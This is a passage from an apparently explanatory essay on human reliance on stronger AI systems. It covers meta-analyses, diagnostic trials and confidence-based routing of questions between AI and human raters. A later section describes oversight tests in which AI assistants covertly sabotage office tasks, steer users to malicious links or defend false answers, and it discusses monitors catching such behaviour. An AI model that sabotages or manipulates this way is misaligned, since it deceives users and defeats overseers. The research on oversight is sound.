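The value of Δ depends on who is assumed to read the signals. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker sees everything about the case and draws every inference from it. In mathematics, the statement of a problem determines its answer, so this decision-maker would always know whether to choose the AI's answer or the person's. She would get 96 of the 100 questions right, and Δ would be 6. The benchmark works well as an upper limit on what people could achieve, which is how Guo and colleagues intend it, but the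 mathematician could reach it only if she could solve the problems herself.

If we count only the signals the overseer can read, and none passes the threshold, then the benchmark equals the baseline. Δ is therefore zero, and both losses require dividing by zero. The appropriate reliance level is 100%, so she cannot over-rely.

An overseer who accepts every answer therefore over-relies if the standard is an ideal reasoner, whose reliance level would be 86%, but relies perfectly if the standard is the best use of the signals she can read. A study that reports over-reliance on an AI much better than its participants should say which standard it used, because only the second standard shows whether the participants could have done better.

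*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a related measure of how much human decisions could add to the information already in an AI's predictions. A high value shows that the human decisions contain useful information that the predictions lack, as they did for the emergency-room doctors, but the person making the final decision may not know when to use it.

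### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Appropriate reliance sometimes becomes ill-defined once an AI is better than its overseer. But people who call it "ill-defined" may be describing any of four situations, most of which call for a different word.

One way the goal breaks down is that the right policy becomes trivial. If the overseer knows that the AI is better and no sign she can read passes the threshold, she should always accept its answer. This policy is well defined, although the losses that divide by Δ are not. But she then contributes nothing to the decision. Douer and Meyer measure a person's responsibility for a decision as the share of uncertainty about her action that remains once the system's output is known. For someone who always accepts, this share is zero, even if the organization formally gives her the final say. In their experiments, participants who were poor at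 the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

A different problem arises when a good policy exists but the overseer cannot know what it is. Amin and colleagues say that to make the best use of an AI, people need to know how reliable it is, how reliable they are themselves, and how the two depend on each other, but people rarely know all three.

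Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration on both sides does not make up for the missing knowledge. They consider fixed rules for combining two parties' calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. The only rules that are always at least as accurate as the less accurate party are those that defer to the same party every time, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities can be less accurate than either party alone, and so can siding with whoever is more confident.

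Suppose a person is 95% sure of her answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 95 of them, so she is perfectly calibrated. If the AI agrees with her on those 95 and disagrees on the other 5, she is wrong every time they disagree. Her 95% confidence is accurate over all 100 questions, but she can't use it to settle a disagreement. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to address this problem. The person's and the AI's errors may be independent, or someone may have data on how their answers jointly relate to the truth. Without either, a right policy for relying on the AI still exists, but the overseer doesn't know what it is.

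In other cases nobody has the ground truth. A difficult mathematical claim is either true or false even if no one can say which, so the overseer's reliance on an AI's verdict was right or wrong by outcome, but nobody can measure it. If someone asks an AI for career advice or a draft of a speech, there may be no fact about whether the output was correct, and then reliance graded by outcome is ill-defined. For such outputs, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures such as how much the user edits the AI's text, which would record what she kept but not whether she should have kept it.

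Finally, the overseer may have no answer of her own. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level only for cases where her answer differs from the AI's. They assume that she can form one, writing that "it is difficult to conceive of reliance without such assumptions." If the mathematician leaves the page blank, the reliance level is undefined, and so are RAIR and RSR, the outcome-graded measures from the previous section. The problem is common with chatbots because users develop an answer over many exchanges, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, which leaves no separate human answer to compare with the AI's.

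If she were asked to guess, the measures could be calculated but would not be meaningful. On yes-or-no questions a coin toss is right half the time, so the threshold for overriding an AI that is 90% accurate would be 9. On the geometry problem a guess would almost never be right, so replacing the AI's answer with one would be pointless whatever warning signs she saw. In practice, rejecting the answer would mean doing something other than guessing, such as paying a specialist to spend several days on the problem.

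### Does strategy grading escape the problem?

A defender of strategy-graded reliance could say that it stays well-defined in all four situations, because the overseer always has an option with the best prospects given what she knows. She should take that option. If she has no answer of her own, she can compare accepting the AI's answer with asking a specialist or leaving the question open. If she does not know how her errors relate to the AI's, she can estimate the relationship.

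This is largely right, and it is a good reason not to call appropriate reliance ill-defined. But most of the conclusion of the argument in premises still stands. Under strategy grading, an overseer who can see no useful sign of whether an answer is correct should treat every answer of a given kind the same way, usually by accepting it. That may be the best policy, but it will not help her catch errors, and catching errors is the reason laws and companies ask for an overseer.

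Strategy grading also requires an expected accuracy for the AI. If overseers have to guess it, two of them can make different guesses and act in opposite ways, yet both will have relied appropriately given their own guesses. To decide which of them was right, someone must have graded the AI's answers on comparable problems. When nobody can grade those answers, the estimate has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the AI's record on easier problems, and someone must then argue that this record predicts the AI's accuracy on the harder ones.

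## What the meta-analyses show when the AI is stronger than the person

If overrides tend to do harm once the AI is clearly better than the overseer, a person working with a strong AI should usually do worse than the AI would alone. There are now enough experiments to check this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

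The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or rated quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score with the AI − average baseline score)/s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects the ratio, which tends to be too large in small samples. For two groups of 20 people, J is 0.98. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with the AI scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

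Augmentation is measured against the person alone, and complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, against the person or the AI, whichever did better alone in that experiment. They found clear augmentation (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but negative complementarity (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The two results are compatible because the average pair did worse than its better member alone but much better than its worse member alone (g = 1.14).

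The complementarity baseline is slightly unfair when the person and the AI are nearly equal, because the higher scorer may have been partly lucky. Luck matters much less when one is far ahead.

### Who was better alone

The average of −0.23 combines gains and losses, and which of the two occurred depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against person alone (g) | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
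|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

When the AI was stronger, people gained more from it than they did when they were stronger themselves, yet the pair fell well short of the AI alone. (The two figures for cases where the person was better should in principle be equal, since the baseline is then the same. They differ because they come from separate statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons on their own, both came to 0.39.)

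The type of task made a significant difference (p = 0.006), but it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, whether it displayed its confidence, or whether the participants were experts. In decision tasks people chose between options or gave a number, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks, taken alone, could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in while the person supplies the ideas.

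A less encouraging explanation is that the AI systems of those years may have been weak at creating things. Pairs beat the AI alone by much more in the creation tasks (g = 1.07) than in the decision tasks (g = 0.22). Vaccaro and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of task and how much from weaker AI.

One experiment in their collection, by Cabrera and others, shows the effect of relative ability quite cleanly. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

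| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but there would be gains and losses even if people made that decision equally well on both tasks. Suppose someone switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right (a RAIR of 0.6) and in 30% of the cases where only she is right (an RSR of 0.7). If her errors are independent of the AI's, she would score about 70% on the reviews, 3 points below the AI, and about 83% on the birds, 2 points above her score alone.

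She is equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones in both cases, but the mix of disagreements is different. Out of 100 reviews, only the AI is right on about 33 and only she is right on about 15, so she loses a lot of accuracy by keeping her own answers. Out of 100 birds, only the AI is right on about 14 and only she is right on about 22, so keeping her own answers is sensible. On the reviews, the participants scored almost exactly what this calculation predicts. On the birds, they scored far higher, so they were probably better at judging the AI there, or the AI happened to fail on birds that people find easy.

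In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI is stronger, its advice raises the person's accuracy towards its own. On the hotel reviews, the AI was 18 percentage points more accurate than participants working alone, and its advice raised their accuracy by 14 points. They didn't match the AI because they still overrode it on some questions, and when the AI is much better, a person's doubts are rarely strong enough to justify an override.

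### The same pattern with generative AI

Few of the systems in the 2024 analysis were generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and hardly overlaps with the 2024 analysis. People working with AI again did better than people working alone (augmentation, g = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (complementarity, g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

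The complementarity result rests on much less evidence, with 171 effect sizes from the 54 of 451 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most experiments on generative AI therefore show that people do better with it than without it, but not whether they would have done better still by copying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 54 may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

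In the 2024 analysis, the losses seemed to be disappearing. The average for complementarity was −0.56 among experiments published in 2020 and 0.11 among those published in the first half of 2023, although the 2023 average was not significantly different from zero. There is no sign in the update that this trend continued. Stronger AI is one possible reason, but another is that the two analyses selected their studies differently.

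The update does not settle whether relative ability again predicted complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of augmentation, with people gaining more from the AI when it was better than they were (p = 0.007), but they report no corresponding effect on complementarity. The augmentation result is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because a person with a better advisor has more to gain even if she ignores much of its advice. So the claim that pairs lose when the AI is stronger and gain when the person is stronger still rests mainly on the 2024 analysis.

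Dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks, was also associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and complementarity (p = 0.031). Explanations were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for complementarity. One would expect this pattern if explanations mostly persuade people to accept more advice without helping them choose which advice to accept.

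Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these findings as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they could not separate factors that tend to occur together. The link between dividing the work and complementarity had a p-value of 0.031, so it could easily be a false positive.

The results also vary widely between experiments. About 94% of the variation in complementarity reflects real differences between experiments or conditions rather than sampling error. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 but is still statistically significant (p = 0.004).

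AI agents did most of the work on the update. They followed citations to 15,495 records, narrowed these to 2,403 by title and abstract, then read the papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra selected the papers to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each step, as did an auditing agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from its 30 papers.

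Finding no errors in thirty papers is reassuring, but nearly 10% of all the papers could still have errors. The two models may also misread the same things. A mistake about which condition counts as "AI alone", for instance, would directly affect the complementarity result. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves ask for larger independent audits.

### Doctors with a better diagnostician

In a late 2023 trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored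 92%.

It is not clear why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. One possible reason is that they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers carefully developed the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

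A more recent trial avoided the problem of prompting by showing doctors AI suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) asked 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants in the AI group first answered on their own, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

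| | Correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|
| Group without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before seeing the suggestions | 25.4% |
| AI group, after seeing the suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The doctors gained a lot from GPT-5 but still finished about 20 points below it. They made far more errors by refusing good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 cases, GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of these, a RAIR of 48%, and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

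The 1 in 69 figure seems to count every answer that was right at first, even where GPT-5 agreed, so one cannot calculate the RSR from it or take it as evidence that the doctors could recognize bad suggestions. They may have spotted the wrong suggestions, seen few of them, or been slow to abandon their own diagnoses. The first answers are also odd, because the AI group did considerably worse than the group without AI before seeing any suggestion. The AI group may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise, in which case the 25.4% understates what they could do alone.

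Better designs can narrow the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a version of GPT-4 customized to collaborate with doctors on diagnosis. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% using two ways of working with the AI, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

None of these trials shows that hospitals should let an AI diagnose patients alone. In the written cases, clinicians had already collected and summarized the facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. A doctor seeing a real patient may also have information that the AI lacks, as the emergency-room doctors did.

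### Pairs that beat a stronger AI

Complementarity may still be possible when the AI is stronger, despite the average loss. In the decision tasks that the 2024 analysis scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons were positive, though some of these will be due to chance. Where the AI was better alone, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate an average effect of −0.53, with a very wide spread. If the true effects were normally distributed with that average and spread, about a third would be above zero.

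Three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed in advance which part of the work the person would do and which the AI would do. In two of them the AI was better than the person, and the pair nevertheless beat both:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
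- In an image classification task, an AI estimated for each image whether it or a person was more likely to be right, and handed over the images on which it expected the person to do better. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.

The therapists supplied information before the AI gave its assessment, and the people classifying images answered the questions they were given. Neither group had to look at a finished AI answer and decide whether to believe it, which is the step where the doctors lost most of their potential gain.

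In the third experiment, dividing the work between people and an AI did not improve the results. Summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8. Over all three experiments, the average effect on complementarity was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

Dividing the work also requires the person to be better than the AI at some part of it. A therapist, for example, can see how a patient moves, but there may be no part of the geometry problem that the mathematician can do and the AI cannot.

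Vaccaro and colleagues note that a hospital might reasonably keep its doctors involved to prevent rare but disastrous errors, even if the doctors and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the doctors prevent these errors, so a hospital that gives this reason should measure how many its doctors catch.

### Complementarity known only afterwards

Neither meta-analysis covers the mathematician's problem. Both include only experiments that measured how well people did with and without the AI, which usually means that the right answers were known. They also leave out tasks that people cannot do alone at all, as Vaccaro and colleagues say of the first analysis.

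The loss from overrides might be smaller on such tasks, because people who know they have no idea of the answer may accept the AI's more readily. But the doctors in the nephrology trial were right only about a quarter of the time at first and still left half of the useful suggestions unused. That result may not apply here, since the doctors had professional opinions to defend, unlike someone who starts with no answer.

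Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise the same timing problem for complementarity that Fok and Weld raised for outcome grading. One can calculate complementarity only afterwards, on cases whose right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the patient in front of her.

Ferrario and colleagues reply that past complementarity can still be evidence. They draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that someone is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process usually gives adequate results. They apply this to a person and an AI working together on a given kind of task under a fixed procedure. If such pairs have repeatedly done better than either member alone, a patient or a hospital manager has some reason to trust the next result, although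 nobody can check it yet.

This seems right as an answer about policy. A hospital can choose a procedure for a thousand patients without knowing whether the AI is correct about today's patient. Likewise, if an audit finds that doctors with the AI do worse than the AI alone, the hospital has grounds to change how they work together, even though the audit doesn't identify any future errors.

But the evidence goes out of date easily. According to Ferrario and colleagues, updates to the model, changes in the kind of case, and learning by the people involved can all undermine it. All three can affect a record of how the person and the AI perform together, but only the first two affect a record of the AI alone. The joint record is also harder to collect, because someone must log the person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision as well as the correct answer. The physicians in the first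 medical trial used GPT-4 in 2023, and their results are a poor guide to how doctors would do with a 2026 model.

Ferrario and colleagues also deny that a reliable pair must show complementarity. If an AI makes no mistakes on a task, no pair can outperform it, but the process is perfectly reliable if the person always defers to it. Two poor performers can also achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while still performing poorly.

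They propose that each institution set the smallest improvement per unit of cost that it considers worthwhile, and judge any gain against that minimum. Suppose a hospital wants at least a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for every hour that doctors spend reviewing 100 cases. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the doctors can add at most one percentage point, and only if they catch every error and never overrule a correct answer. The review is therefore worth at most ten hours per 100 cases, or six minutes per case.

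## Experiments with human raters who are less accurate than the AI

When an AI is more accurate than its overseer, her overrides usually lose more correct answers than they gain. Confidence-based routing avoids this problem by settling in advance who answers which question. The AI's answer stands when its confidence is high, and a person answers when it is low. It takes four steps:

1. The AI answers every question and gives each answer a confidence score.
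2. Using a sample of questions with an answer key, researchers compare the AI's accuracy with people's at each level of confidence and choose a threshold.
3. Where the score is above the threshold, the AI's answer is final.
4. People answer the remaining questions, with or without help from the AI.

Suppose again that the AI is right on 90 of 100 questions and the person on 60. The AI has low confidence on 10 questions and gets only 4 of them right. If she answers those 10 instead and gets 6 right, the pair scores 92. She improves the score without having to judge any AI answer, even though she is much less accurate overall. There is no gain if she finds the same questions hard; with only 3 of the 10 right, the pair would score 89. There is also no gain if the confidence score is unrelated to accuracy, because the AI would then be right on about 9 of the 10 questions she answers, and the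 pair would score about 87.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, name the same two conditions. The AI's confidence must be well calibrated, and people's errors must differ from the AI's. Routing also needs a confidence score that discriminates, meaning it tends to be lower for wrong answers, because even a score that is perfectly calibrated in the strict sense may not show which answers are wrong. Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse because some researchers use one word for both. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), for example, applies "well-calibrated" to someone who is confident when right and uncertain when wrong, which is discrimination.

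### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested routing on the task of judging whether sentences were accurate, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Their AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. They also recruited 475 people online to check the same sentences without the AI.

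Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of the five or so who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

| Sentences | AI | People (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
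| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |

Both conditions held. The AI's accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower on the low-confidence sentences, while people's was only about 11 points lower, so people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. Routing was 89.3% accurate, significantly more than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

The gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 sentences. It may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. But the rule also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the gain does not depend on that exact threshold. A more serious limitation is that people would never review the sentences where the AI's confidence was high, which included about 125 of its roughly 236 errors.

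### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help might easily have made their ratings less accurate. The researchers divided raters into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

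Only one kind of help significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters (p = 0.023). The difference between the forms of help is clearer when one separates the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
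|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the last group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters could check them. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they also led raters to accept many of its mistakes. In signal detection terms, they mainly made raters more willing to agree with the AI. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who does no better than chance. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ is roughly 0.85 for unaided raters, 0.95 for those shown everything listed in its last row, and 1.18 for those shown only the search results and quotations.

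Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group, so a single p-value of 0.023 could be due to chance. They also classified the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were sound. Raters in the quotations group may therefore sometimes have seen good evidence for the right answer without the AI's wrong verdict.

Other forms of help that revealed less of the AI's opinion did not work as well. Neither search results alone nor a one-round debate made a significant difference. In the debate, raters saw one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. The debate group had about twice as much text to read as any other, and Jain and colleagues suggest that some raters may have ignored it.

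Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In a further test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they scored at least 80%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

### When the benefit of assistance disappeared

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotations experiment with a larger group. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the accuracy of routing to 91.3%. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% with unaided raters.

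But the 89.3% came from the first round, whereas the larger group was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore be due to practice. Their third wave supports this explanation, since unaided individuals were by then right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing was about equally accurate with unaided raters (90.3%) and with raters who saw the quotations (90.5%). Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made individuals significantly worse on the low-confidence sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%).

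Routing beat the AI alone in every wave, but showing evidence helped further only among less practised raters. An organization that finds a good way to help its reviewers would therefore have to keep testing it as they gain experience.

### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking may suit routing unusually well, since a person with a search engine can often find the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* drew on 1,886 questions from nine sources to test routing between GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 400 people recruited online. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of that source's questions. They used 40% of the remaining questions to choose thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results.

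| Test set | Questions | People (majority vote) | AI | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up online) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
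| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing gained 0.4 percentage points, or four questions (three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond). The study was far too small to distinguish a gain that small from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had it, would have reached 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%. The actual router achieved less than a twentieth of that 8.9-point gain.

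That ceiling is too high because it counts lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin is right half the time when the AI is wrong. On SHADE-Arena, where the AI is right 57.8% of the time, pairing it with a coin gives a ceiling of about 79%, but no router could tell which tosses were right. Many of the 952 questions were harder to guess than a yes-or-no question, so some of the 8.9% must reflect real knowledge, but it is unclear how much.

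### Why confidence did not find the right questions

The researchers examined 122 questions on which the AI's confidence was low for that test set. The AI was right on 37.7% of them, so low confidence did identify hard questions. But the majority vote of unaided people was right on only 35.2%, so giving all 122 to people would have produced three fewer correct answers. On the DeepMind sentences, by contrast, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI where its confidence was low.

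People correctly answered roughly 85 questions that the AI got wrong, but only 19 of these were among the 122 on which the AI was less confident. The AI was more confident in its wrong answers to the rest, so a rule that hands low-confidence questions to people would tend to miss them.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting. Combining human and model forecasts brings a gain only if their errors are related in a certain way. On several benchmarks, the errors of current models did not meet this condition, and prompting the models to make different errors had little effect.

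Confidence was even less useful on the three deception test sets. A measure called the AUROC shows how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best confidence measure reached 0.81 on a sample of 191 questions from all eight test sets, but all 39 measures the researchers tried were close to 0.5 on the deception transcripts.

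Recalibrating the scores cannot fix this. If an AI reports 95% confidence in all its answers and is right on 60% of them, recalibration can lower every score to 60%. The scores will then be accurate on average but still won't show which answers are wrong.

### Showing people the AI's two best answers

As noted earlier, showing people the AI's two most likely answers to these 122 questions helped mainly where the AI was already right. Each answer came with a short explanation, and individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% overall:

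| | Unaided | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The small rise on the 76 questions could easily be chance (p = 0.213). About two-thirds of the overall gain came from the other 46 questions, where a router could have been right by keeping the AI's answer. This is why a large improvement in people's own accuracy added almost nothing to the accuracy of the human-AI pair. Using a majority vote instead of individual answers also reduced people's own improvement to 3.3 points.

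People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Catching an error was often not enough to answer correctly, since those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

### Detecting deception

Of these tasks, the deception tests most resemble the work AI safety researchers want human overseers to do. Participants read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly AI tutor might be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may secretly sabotage something while carrying out an ordinary office task. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending false answers.

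People and the AI seemed to notice different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. Routing transcripts by the kind of threat they contain might work much better than routing them by confidence. But the researchers found this pattern by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards, and nobody has yet shown that it holds on new transcripts.

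Accuracy on SHADE-Arena was also low in absolute terms. Of its 106 transcripts, 71 were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored 67%. The AI scored 59.4% on the full set, and people scored 42.2% on the part used for testing. Much of the disagreement between them could therefore come from guessing.

Another form of help, called subtask delegation, failed on these tests. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. This worked fairly well on questions that required several separate facts, raising accuracy on the low-confidence part of FACTS Search from 45% to 55%. But the method got all 17 low-confidence deception transcripts wrong. In one, a tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI turned the transcript into ten questions about weeds,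 groundcover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people couldn't catch the problem from the questions they received.

These results may understate what people can contribute, because the participants were not experts and tests like GPQA Diamond depend heavily on expert knowledge. The researchers also let people in the unaided condition search for information with AI tools, which may have made their errors more like the AI's.

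### A larger follow-up

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always chose the right answer when either had it would reach 78.0%.

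A second AI was less useful than people as a source of different answers. On the held-out questions, a perfect router would have reached 74.9% accuracy choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% choosing between either model and people. This is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are slightly less accurate than the AI.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and type of rater. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the AI alone and the people alone. Improving the calibration of the confidence scores did not reliably make them more useful for identifying errors.

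Assistance again made people's errors more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, but committees that had seen three candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. This happened even though Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence. The comparison was not randomized, and the AI that suggested the candidates had no web search, so some of its suggestions were probably worse than they could have been. On FACTS questions, which depend on search, committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points.

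Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected candidate tests most often because AI already did too well on them. For instance, the AI scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden backdoors in code. Their results show that people can add something where AI is still weak, but not how many oversight tasks are of this kind.

The fact-checking study and the two later ones are not independent, since Rishub Jain worked on all three. According to *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, members of the DeepMind project have since left to found a nonprofit that does this kind of research. They have good reason to hope that combining people and AI works, which makes their disappointing results more credible.

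### Checking the confidence score

Routing uses the AI's confidence score, instead of the person's judgment, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The mathematician from the earlier example could follow a rule such as "send every answer with confidence below 0.62 to a specialist" without understanding any algebraic geometry. But someone must first have used correct labels to find out that answers below 0.62 are often wrong and that the specialist does better on them.

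In the fact-checking study, the labels came from better human raters. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate.

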